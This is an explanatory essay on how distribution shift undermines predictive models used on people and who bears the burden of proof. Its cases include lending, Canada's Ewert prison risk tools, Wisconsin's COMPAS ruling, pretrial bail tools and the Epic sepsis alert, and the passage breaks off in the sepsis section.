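# Accountability for Machine-Learning Decisions When Conditions Change

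## How a change in conditions undermines a model's decisions

Accountability for machine-learning decisions concerns who must explain and justify the use of a predictive model on people, and what those people can do when its output goes against them. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to identify patients who need urgent attention, and courts and welfare offices to sort people by risk. The case for using a model usually rests on a test in which its developers compare its predictions with known outcomes for a particular group of people, in a particular place and period. When the people, the place, the period or the model itself changes, the test result may no longer apply to decisions made with the model. The organisation then has weaker grounds for relying on the model, and a person who wants to object may have no way of knowing that.

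### From features to a decision

A model's inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income, age and existing debts. In training, a program searches for a formula that fits past cases with known outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. The formula then gives each new applicant a score, often an estimated probability, such as a 14% chance of default.

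Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold, which someone has to set. A lender that refuses everyone above 10% would turn this applicant away, while one with a threshold of 20% would approve her using the same model and score. A lower threshold means refusing more people who would have repaid but lending to fewer who would not. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice between those mistakes as an ethical one that the decision maker has to make.

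Many automated decisions involve no forecast. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes software that applies rules written by officials, such as an income limit for a benefit, from systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and decide on that basis. An income limit can be unfair or badly chosen, but unlike a risk score, it makes no prediction that could become wrong when the population changes.

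### Changes in the world and changes in the model

Here x stands for the features and y for the outcome. P(x) describes the mix of cases, or how often each combination of features occurs. P(y|x) describes the link between features and outcome, such as the share of people with particular features who default. Their product is the joint distribution P(x, y), which is a full statistical description of the cases. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution differs between the data developers used to build or test a model and the cases the model meets in use, written p_train ≠ p_test in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The joint distribution can be split in two ways, P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these parts changes.

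In a **covariate shift**, the mix of cases changes but the link between their features and the outcome stays the same. For example, a bank might open a branch in a university town and get many more young applicants. A 20-year-old with a given income and credit history is as likely to repay as before. This would be harmless if the model had learned that link exactly, but models tend to do worse on people who were rare in the training data. Suppose a model errs on 5% of older applicants and 20% of young ones. If the share of young applicants rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate nearly doubles, from 6.5% to 12.5%.

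In a **label shift**, the base rate P(y) changes, while cases with and without the outcome look as they did before. Flu in winter is an example. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 5% of people have flu, someone with a cough has about a 30% chance of having it. When 20% have flu, that chance rises to 67%. So P(y|x) changes here too, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about symptoms in a pandemic. But everyone's odds of flu, with or without a cough, go up by the same factor (4.75 in this example), so a developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem.

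**Concept shift** is a change in the link between features and outcome that no such factor can account for. The same features now go with a different probability of the outcome. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the name for the same drink depends on the region. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause, and notes that covariate shift also occurs in credit scoring. Some definitions are narrower. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term only for cases in which P(x) or P(y) stays fixed, and puts messier changes in a separate category. Both concept shift in this narrower sense and the messier changes are hard to adapt to, because nobody knows in advance how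 the link will change.

Concept shift can also be invisible. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same, so anyone who looked only at the pictures would see no change. Monitoring applicants can reveal a new mix of people, but a change in how their features relate to the outcome shows up only once somebody records outcomes. Label shift and covariate shift are milder, but under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish them. An analyst also has to know whether the features cause the outcome, as a borrower's circumstances lead to default, or the outcome causes the features, as a disease produces symptoms.

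Sometimes using a model changes the conditions it depends on. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose data associate Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords without any change in their finances, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

A change in the model is different from a change in conditions. The provider, which makes or supplies the model, may retrain it, replace a component or alter how it runs for the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide about people. Two identical applicants can then get different scores a week apart even if conditions have not changed. In Freiesleben and colleagues' notation, p(x) is the true probability of the outcome for someone with features x, and p̂(x) is the model's estimate of it. A change in the link between features and outcome alters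 p, whereas an update to the model alters p̂. Either can create a gap between the two. Evidence of a changed link comes from observed outcomes, while evidence of an updated model is in the provider's version records, if the provider kept any.

### What a test on past data can support

Developers usually test a model on data held out from training. The average loss over those n cases, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is the empirical risk. A deployer needs to know the true risk, which is the expected loss over the cases the model will actually face. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives two conditions for the empirical risk to be a reliable estimate of the true risk: the test set must be large enough, and the cases in practice must follow the same probability distribution as the known data. A developer can meet the first condition by collecting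 more test data, but has no control over whether next year's applicants resemble last year's.

The reasoning is the same as in any sample survey. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer defended sampling in 1897 by comparing a small barrel with a very large one. If draws taken in every direction from each barrel show practically the same contents, then a closer study of the small barrel supports conclusions about the large one. Kiaer's inference is sound as long as the contents of the large barrel don't change afterwards.

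Test data may also differ from real cases from the start. The textbook describes a startup, advised by some of its authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease found mostly in older men. Blood from healthy older men was difficult to get, so the company asked university students to donate instead. A model could then tell the sick group from the healthy one with near-perfect accuracy, because the groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Sick and healthy people taking the test in practice would not differ in these ways, so the money spent was wasted.

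Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a similar fault in a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images with Covid came from one collection and those without it from another, and the model picked up differences between the collections, including the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Held-out images from the same two collections have the same differences, so the model scores very well on them. Vandenburgh compares beliefs formed this way to reading the correct time from a stopped clock. He also points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right. If the prevalence rises to 10%, the accuracy of a model that never reports the disease drops from 98% to 90%, although it misses every sick patient in both cases.

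Some philosophers would answer that bad reasons matter only if they make a model less accurate in real use. Vandenburgh also requires that the model's answer could not easily have been wrong if circumstances had been slightly different. This disagreement matters much less in practice when conditions do change. A model that relies on shoulder space will lose accuracy as soon as a hospital positions its patients differently, so people who care only about accuracy also have reason to worry about that reliance.

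### Who owes an account, and who has to prove what

If a test result can become outdated, someone should be accountable for relying on it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The possibility of consequences, even informal ones, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, may still be very effective at securing redress.

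Bovens had public authorities in mind, but the definition also fits a private lender or a software supplier. Many disclosures do not meet it. A deployer that publishes its model's accuracy on a website is being transparent, but under Bovens's definition it is accountable only if a particular forum can question the figure and act on the answer. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses that accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. For a model in daily use, the conduct under review should include last month's decision to keep running it as well as the decision to buy it.

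Huang and Grote distinguish between an organisation's account of a model as a whole and its account of a decision the model made about one person. *Justification* covers the grounds for using a model at all, for everyone it will decide about. It has an epistemic part (whether the model is reliable) and a moral part (whether its use is fair and legitimate). The moral part depends on the epistemic part because an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to meet demands of fairness. Developers and the authorities that use the model bear the burden of proof. Laypeople cannot be expected to audit software, so experts have to provide assurance through documentation, validation, audits and monitoring after deployment.

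*Contestability* concerns a single past decision. Huang and Grote define it as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The person has to detect the error. The information must meet a "triggering standard", which means enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. Reversing the decision outright requires evidence that meets a stricter "overturn standard". For simplicity, they assume a fully automated decision; if an official has the last word, the person must also work out how the official interpreted the score. Other writers define contestability much more broadly, to include the legitimacy of the whole system. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow sense because the information that justifies a model for a population may be useless to a person contesting a single refusal.

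*Recourse* is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision next time, such as gaining more work experience before applying again. Huang and Grote assign no burden of proof for recourse. On their account, recourse presupposes that the decision was unproblematic, so neither side is trying to prove anything.

Placing the burden of justification on developers and deployers is partly a proposal for reform. Wang and colleagues say that civil society has so far had to show that predictive systems do harm. They want every such system to count as illegitimate by default until its developer justifies it. They illustrate the danger with the invented state of West Dakota, which drops its minimum driving age and grants licences based on predicted accident risk. The training data included no drivers under 16, and the developers used speeding violations as a stand-in for accidents, so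 the safety gain is much smaller than promised. People who pass the assessment then conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks. One objection to the proposal, which Huang and Grote acknowledge, is that it sets a double standard, because institutions seldom test their hand-written rules or their officials' judgement this strictly. That is a fair complaint about institutions, but a weaker defence of a system adopted for its measured accuracy, since that measurement is what is in doubt.

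Distribution shift makes this division of labour awkward. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a patient contests a prediction from a model that is 95% accurate and has to argue that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong. The example assumes that proper testing has established the 95%. After a shift, perhaps nobody knows whether the figure still holds, and finding out requires evidence from hundreds or thousands of other people's cases. The deployer may have those records, but the person contesting the prediction almost certainly does not.

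### One refusal, before and after a shift

Freiesleben and colleagues offer two definitions of a correct decision, and whether a shift has made a particular decision wrong depends on which one is used. Both take the decision maker's own principles as given. Let y = 1 mean that an applicant would default, and let decision 1 be a refusal. The *normatively correct* decision matches the truth about the individual, d*(i) = y(i), so the lender refuses those who would default and lends to the rest. No lender can know in advance who would default. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the features warrant given the lender's threshold τ, so d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate p̂ and the features on file, which may contain mistakes. It is normatively or epistemically contestable if it differs from the corresponding correct decision.

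An invented lender uses a default-risk threshold of 10%. For one kind of applicant, such as people on short contracts in a particular trade, the true risk and the model's estimate are both 14%. Then the trade recovers and these applicants' true risk falls to 6%, while the risk of other applicants does not change. This is a concept shift, because the same features now correspond to a different probability. Nobody updates the model. The table adds two variations, one in which the provider updates the model and one in which only the model changes.

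| Situation | True risk | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 14% | 14% | Refuse | Refuse |
| After the shift, same model | 6% | 14% | Lend | Refuse |
| After the shift, updated model | 6% | 6% | Lend | Lend |
| No shift, faulty model update | 14% | 6% | Refuse | Lend |

The refusal was epistemically correct before the recovery and is epistemically wrong after it. The number of normative errors changes little. Of 100 such applicants, 86 would have repaid before the shift and 94 would repay after it, so most refusals misjudged the individual in both periods. Before the shift, the lender could reply that it had accepted this kind of mistake when it chose its threshold. It loses that defence after the shift, because lending is now the correct decision under its own threshold.

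An explanation of the decision would not help the applicant notice the shift. Suppose the lender tells her that the model put her risk at 14% and that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract. If that describes the model accurately, the explanation is the same before and after the shift, because it depends only on the model and her features, and neither has changed. As recourse, it is worse than useless after the shift, because it sends her to find a permanent job to qualify for a loan that the lender's own rule already warrants. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision, but she would first need a reason to suspect that the risk for people like her had fallen.

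Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions don't specify a time, so reading p(x) as the risk at a particular time is an application of their definitions, not a claim they make. On this reading, if the risk fell in June, an applicant whom the lender refused in September has an epistemic ground for reversing the decision, but an applicant with the same features refused in March does not, though she could reasonably apply again. To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to establish when the risk fell. The lender's repayment records are poor evidence of this because the people it refused never had a loan to repay.

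## Prison and bail risk scores used on people they were not tested on

Prisoners are even less likely than loan applicants to get the records that would show whether a risk score works for people like them. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, challenged five assessment tools because their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The possible shift was a difference between the people in the research and the people in the prisons, rather than a change in the tools or in Ewert, and the prison service had never measured it.

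### Five tools and eighteen years of complaints

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used five assessment tools. It used the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) to assess both psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide predict violent reoffending, and the Static-99 predicts sexual and violent reoffending. The sex offender version of the Violence Risk Scale predicts sexual reoffending and is used with treatment programmes.

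These tools are far simpler than most machine-learning models. The current version of the Static-99, for example, has ten items, such as previous sex offences, which add up to a score between −3 and 12. But *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment* points out that anyone who uses them still assumes the people being assessed do not differ, in ways that matter for risk, from the people studied when the tools were developed and validated.

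Ewert was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent over 30 years in medium and maximum security. The trial judge found that officials had considered scores from some of the tools when they set his security classification, decided whether to recommend parole, and refused him escorted temporary absences. The scores were one factor among several in these decisions.

Ewert filed his first grievance in April 2000. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* describes how the prison service responded. It dismissed the first complaint within about two months and a second in August, writing that it had consulted a psychologist, Marnie Rice, who saw no particular reason why one of the tests would be invalid for Native men. In February 2003 it told Ewert that it had asked the Alberta Board of Psychologists for advice, which a court later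 found it had never obtained. It dismissed further complaints in 2003 and 2005 while assuring him that its researchers were reviewing the tools. One of its own employees wrote in an internal email that such measures artificially inflated the ratings of Aboriginal prisoners, and that Ewert would probably win and deserved to.

The Federal Court dismissed Ewert's first case in 2007, partly because the promised review was under way, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed in 2008 that he had brought it too early. When a new case reached trial in 2015, there was still no evidence that the service had finished the review. The trial judge ruled for Ewert and barred the service from using the scores on him. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2016, and Ewert appealed to the Supreme Court.

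### The duty to check

Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this was a rule about record-keeping. On that reading, the service had to record Ewert's score correctly but did not have to check whether the score was valid.

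Justice Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, disagreed. The section covers "any information", and the knowledge that a man is at high risk of violent reoffending is information about him in the ordinary sense of the word. The government had also defended the tools as objective, unlike a clinician's impressions. Wagner replied that if the tools are useful because scientists can validate them, there is even more reason to require the service to check their accuracy.

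Ewert therefore had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the service had not taken all reasonable steps. The Court of Appeal had instead required him to prove that the tools gave wrong results, which, as Matychuk points out, took evidence that only the service could provide. Under the Supreme Court's test, a challenger may in practice have to show some reason to doubt the information, and Ewert had several. The service had known of the concerns since 2000 and had already stopped using other tools on Indigenous prisoners because of similar concerns. Researchers in other countries had tested at least some of the five tools on minority groups, and research in Canada would have been challenging but feasible.

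Wagner also relied on section 4(g) of the Act, which requires prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of Indigenous people and other groups. He read it as an instruction to pursue equal outcomes, which identical treatment may not achieve. Indigenous prisoners were already more likely than others to get a high security classification and to serve more of their sentence before release. Tools that overestimated their risk could widen these gaps, while underestimates could endanger the public.

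The court found that the tools were unproven for Indigenous prisoners, not that they were wrong about Ewert or about Indigenous prisoners in general. Ewert's own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or profound. A 2013 study suggested that the PCL-R predicted reoffending by Indigenous offenders, though Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. Rice, now the government's expert witness, said that all the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The trial judge gave her evidence little weight. Cunliffe (2020) recounts in *Charter Rights, State Expertise* that Rice had helped to develop two of the five tools and had not disclosed this in her expert report.

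This uncertainty was enough for Ewert to win under section 24(1), but not under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution. Section 7 of the Charter protects liberty and security of the person. To show that using the tools was arbitrary or overbroad, Ewert had to prove that their use had no rational connection with the aim of predicting reoffending, and a tool of unknown accuracy may still predict something. He also asked the court to recognise a new principle, that the state must obey the law, but gave no detailed argument for it. His equality claim under section 15 failed because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment.

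All nine judges rejected the Charter claims. Cunliffe objects that the court places a demanding burden on people who challenge the state's specialist knowledge, and largely ignores how this affects the practical value of their rights. Ewert's case supports her objection, because the service had failed to do the research, and the lack of that research protected it from the Charter claims.

### Where would the duty stop?

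Justices Rowe and Côté would have dismissed the appeal. They shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction, but they took "information" to mean facts such as age, criminal record and behaviour in prison. Section 24(2) lets prisoners request corrections to such facts, and Rowe found it implausible that Parliament had used the same word in two senses in consecutive subsections. In his view, the service would breach the section if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as one in the 89th, but a prisoner who objected to the test itself should file a grievance and, if necessary, ask a court to review the decision.

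Rowe also asked whether the service would have to test the tools separately for Métis and other Indigenous people, for men and women, and for people who live on reserves and those who do not, and how valid a tool must be to count as accurate. These are good questions, because each division leaves fewer cases to test on. Wagner answered them only in part. He said that the Act requires all *reasonable* steps, which vary with the context, and that in this case credible concerns had been on record for almost two decades.

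### What Ewert won, and what the service has done since

The court declared that the service had breached section 24(1). To keep using the tools, the service had at least to research whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them. But the court set no deadline, and it did not restore the trial judge's ban on using the scores on Ewert. The declaration also left every past decision about him in force. In Huang and Grote's terms, Ewert had successfully challenged the justification for using the tools on a whole group, but to overturn any past decision he would still have to apply for judicial review of that decision.

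The Correctional Investigator, Canada's prison ombudsman, then called on the service to say publicly how it would respond to the judgment and to have independent experts test all the tools it used on Indigenous offenders. Indigenous Watchdog reproduces this recommendation for 2019–20.

The service's main published work since then concerns a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff set a prisoner's initial security level. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), studies guided by outside academics found that the scale had predictive validity at intake across the groups examined, including Indigenous men and women. The service was also developing a guide to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history and strengths. The overview gives no new results for any of the five tools Ewert challenged.

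The custody scale had passed earlier tests on Indigenous men too. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) still calls periodic revalidation necessary, which is close to what Ewert had been asking for since 2000. A class action in the Federal Court disputes the scale's fairness. According to Indigenous Watchdog's summary of *Globe and Mail* reporting, the lawsuit followed an investigation by the newspaper, which found that some of the service's main risk tools were biased against racialised and female prisoners. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a scale can rank prisoners within each group roughly correctly by risk and still give one group harsher ratings than its behaviour warrants.

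Outcomes have not improved much. In June 2024, the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* described the disparities for Indigenous prisoners as persisting and, in some cases, worse than at the time of the judgment. Indigenous people made up a third of those in federal custody. The office's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* still raises over-classification as a concern. These disparities have many causes, so they do not prove that the tools are inaccurate.

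The Government of British Columbia has shown that a tool can be tested separately for Indigenous people. It evaluated its own tool for people under community supervision over follow-up periods of two and four years, and reported that the tool predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. However, the evaluators found that officers scored some items inconsistently.

### What a validation study can find

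Lee, Hanson and Blais later wrote *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* in response to Ewert's case, and it supplies some of the evidence missing from the trial. They combined five Canadian samples of men with a history of sexual crimes, 653 of them Indigenous and 1,560 White, and tested the Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five tools. Hanson is a co-author of the tool, but none of the three researchers receives royalties from it.

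They tested the scores for discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well the scores separate people who reoffend from people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of .50 is no better than tossing a coin. *Calibration* is whether the percentage attached to a score matches the share of people with that score who reoffend. The table gives the results for sexual reoffending within five years, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

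| | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 97 of 599 (16.2%) | 164 of 1,375 (11.9%) |
| AUC | .61 (.55 to .67) | .70 (.66 to .74) |
| Estimated rate at a score of 2 | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| Odds multiplied by, for each extra point | 1.21 (1.09 to 1.35) | 1.36 (1.26 to 1.46) |

Lee and colleagues describe the tool's accuracy as similar for the two groups. That seems to overstate the similarity over five years, where the AUC confidence intervals barely overlap. The gap was smaller over ten years, with AUCs of .66 and .72. A related tool, the Static-2002R, predicted sexual reoffending only for the White men.

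In the calibration figures, Indigenous men with a score of 2 reoffended at nearly twice the rate of White men with the same score, so a percentage based on White men would *understate* their risk, the opposite of what Ewert had feared. But each extra point adds less to the risk of an Indigenous man. With the study's average coefficients, the log-odds of reoffending at score s are −2.175 + 0.190(s − 2) for Indigenous men and −2.797 + 0.306(s − 2) for White men. The two lines cross at a score of about 7.4. At a score of 9, the formulas give 30% for Indigenous men and 34% for White men, so the same percentage table would *overstate* the risk of an Indigenous man.

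In a label shift, the odds of reoffending would differ between the two groups by the same factor at every score. Here the factor falls from 1.9 at a score of 2 to 0.8 at a score of 9, which suggests concept shift. The evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals for the two slopes overlap and a score of 9 is far above either group's average. The men also came from samples selected for high risk. Official records of reoffending depend partly on policing, and Lee and colleagues note that Indigenous people in Canada are more likely to be arrested and convicted.

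The study also shows why Rowe's question about subgroups is hard to answer. One of the five samples had 26 Indigenous men with five years of follow-up, and five of them reoffended. The tool's AUC for these men was .60, with a confidence interval from .25 to .96, so the tool could be anything from much worse than chance to nearly perfect. A separate test for Métis men on and off reserves would often produce similarly wide intervals unless the service pooled many years of cases, and conditions could change again during those years.

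### A warning with every score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court responded to a similar lack of local evidence by requiring a written warning. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. In his sentencing report, COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses criminal records and an interview, rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation.

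Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the scores' accuracy because the company, Northpointe, kept its formula secret. The scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and they took his sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis added that a sentencing judge would not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

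The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the scores, it reasoned, and the trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and any report with COMPAS scores must come with a set of cautions:

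- Northpointe treats the way it calculates the scores as a trade secret.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools must be "constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy" as populations change.
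- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Re-norming matters because COMPAS reports risk on a scale from 1 to 10 relative to a norm group. If the people who come before the courts change and the norm group does not, an 8 no longer means the same thing. The caution mentions this problem but does not specify who must re-norm the scores, how often, or what happens to the scores if nobody does.

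A warning of this kind gives a defence lawyer a reason to ask the judge to give the score less weight, but it does little else for the defendant. Because the text is the same for everyone, it cannot help him show that his own score is wrong or meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard for a review. The *Harvard Law Review*, in a 2017 comment on the case, also doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms are and judges have few ways to evaluate the tools. The lack of a local validation study was central to Ewert's victory, but in Loomis's case it was only something for the judge to bear in mind.

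### Bail reform and "zombie predictions"

A norm group goes out of date faster when the authorities are trying to change the behaviour that the tool predicts. Koepke and Robinson (2018) make this argument about bail in the United States in *Danger Ahead*. Courts there use risk tools to predict whether an accused person, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be arrested again. Many places have adopted these tools as part of reforms meant to keep more people out of jail, alongside measures such as court reminders and support services. But developers had to build the tools from data on people released before these reforms. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" because the scores still reflect the old risks after the reforms have reduced them. They expect such tools to overstate risk systematically, particularly for defendants of colour.

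Courts can cause concept shift themselves by sending reminders, which make a person with the same record less likely to miss court. *Reducing Courts' Failure-to-Appear Rate by Written Reminders* (Bornstein et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 7,865 people charged with minor offences in Nebraska. Of those who got no reminder, 12.6% failed to appear, compared with 8.3% of those who got a postcard that also mentioned the penalties for not appearing. A model built on the first group and used on the second would overstate the average risk by about half. If a court imposed extra conditions on everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the average defendant in the second group would get them even though his actual risk was below the threshold.

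A court can respond by revalidating the tool on its own recent cases and correcting the percentages. Koepke and Robinson largely accept this. They think reformers would do better to focus on other measures, but they want any tool that remains in use to be continually recalibrated on recent, local data. If reminders reduced everyone's odds of missing court by the same factor, a single correction would be enough.

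Reminders probably do not work that evenly. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court because he forgets dates, and another has a 20% chance because he may leave the state. Reminders might cut the first man's risk to 15% and do nothing for the second. The old tool then ranks them in the wrong order, and adjusting the percentages attached to its scores will not fix that. The same limitation applies to Static-99R. A separate table for Indigenous men would correct the percentage for a score of 2 from 5.7% to 10.2%, but the AUC would stay at .61 because the scores would still rank the men in the same order. Raising it would require different items or weights.

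The direction of the error also needs to be measured. New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 and introduced a risk tool across the state. According to the state judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, the court appearance rate was 92.7% for defendants released in 2014 and 89.4% for those released in 2017. The share charged with a new serious crime while awaiting trial rose from 12.7% to 13.7%. Changes in who was released may account for some of this, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reminders or support. Still, given these figures, we can't assume that a tool built on older cases overstates risk. Koepke and Robinson argue strongly that old predictions are unreliable after a reform, but their case that the error always goes in the same direction is weaker.

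Revalidation also takes time. A court has to wait for the outcomes of people released under the new rules, and keeps using the old scores in the meantime. Like the lender, it has no outcomes for the people it did not release.

### What the challenger has to prove

Under section 24(1), a Canadian prisoner has to show that there was a credible reason for doubt and that the prison service did not look into it. Ewert could show this largely from the service's own letters and admissions, but the ruling only required the service to do research, not to make a new decision. He would have needed the results of that research to prove a Charter claim. A defendant in Wisconsin has to show, without seeing the formula, that the information before the judge was inaccurate and that the judge relied on it. Nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin, but that does not count as inaccuracy.

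A defendant who claims that his bail score is a zombie prediction needs to know when the developers collected their data, what the court has changed since then, and how often people with his score now miss court. He may find the collection dates in the tool's documentation, and the court's changes are usually public. The current rate of missed appearances is in the court system's records, which he is unlikely to get in a short bail hearing. A duty like the one in section 24(1), or like those in newer European and American laws that require checks after deployment, would let him point to the age of the data and the court's changes, and leave the state to show how often people with his score now miss court.

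## A hospital sepsis alert and the problem of detecting failure

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient has become seriously ill, while a court may wait months to learn whether a defendant missed a hearing. Hospitals should therefore be well placed to notice when a risk score stops working. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good test of this because hundreds of American hospitals have used it, researchers have examined it repeatedly, and one hospital switched it off when its patients changed.

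Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built its model to warn staff early. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to check the patient.

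### What the first independent test found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 adult patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The hospital used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The study's figures give these counts:

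| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, was 33% (843 of 2,552). *Positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were right, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. *Specificity*, the share of stays without sepsis that had no alert, was 83%. *Negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged stays that were free of sepsis, was 95%, only slightly higher than the 93% of all stays that were free of sepsis.

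Unlike these four figures, the AUC, which Lee and colleagues used for the Static-99R, does not depend on the threshold. It measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without. The sepsis model's AUC was .63, while Epic had reported .76 to .83. The alert also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so it could have helped about four patients a week over the 45-week study.

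Epic disputed the result. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company replied that the hospital's threshold was low, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The threshold can't explain the AUC, and raising it would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more cases, but tuning the model might have helped.

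Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal health agencies use. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but measured something less useful. Some of the gap in AUC may therefore come from the different definitions of sepsis rather than from distribution shift. Anyone who compares a model's accuracy in two places has to rule this out before attributing a gap to distribution shift.

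Epic's definition has a more serious problem, because the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor and so could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers later used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. A test that includes later data can make such a model look accurate even if it gives no early warning.

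### Switching off the alert in April 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had complained of too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the excess to a change in the hospital's patients that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a concept shift, because Covid-19 also causes fever, so the same temperature now went with a different probability of bacterial sepsis.

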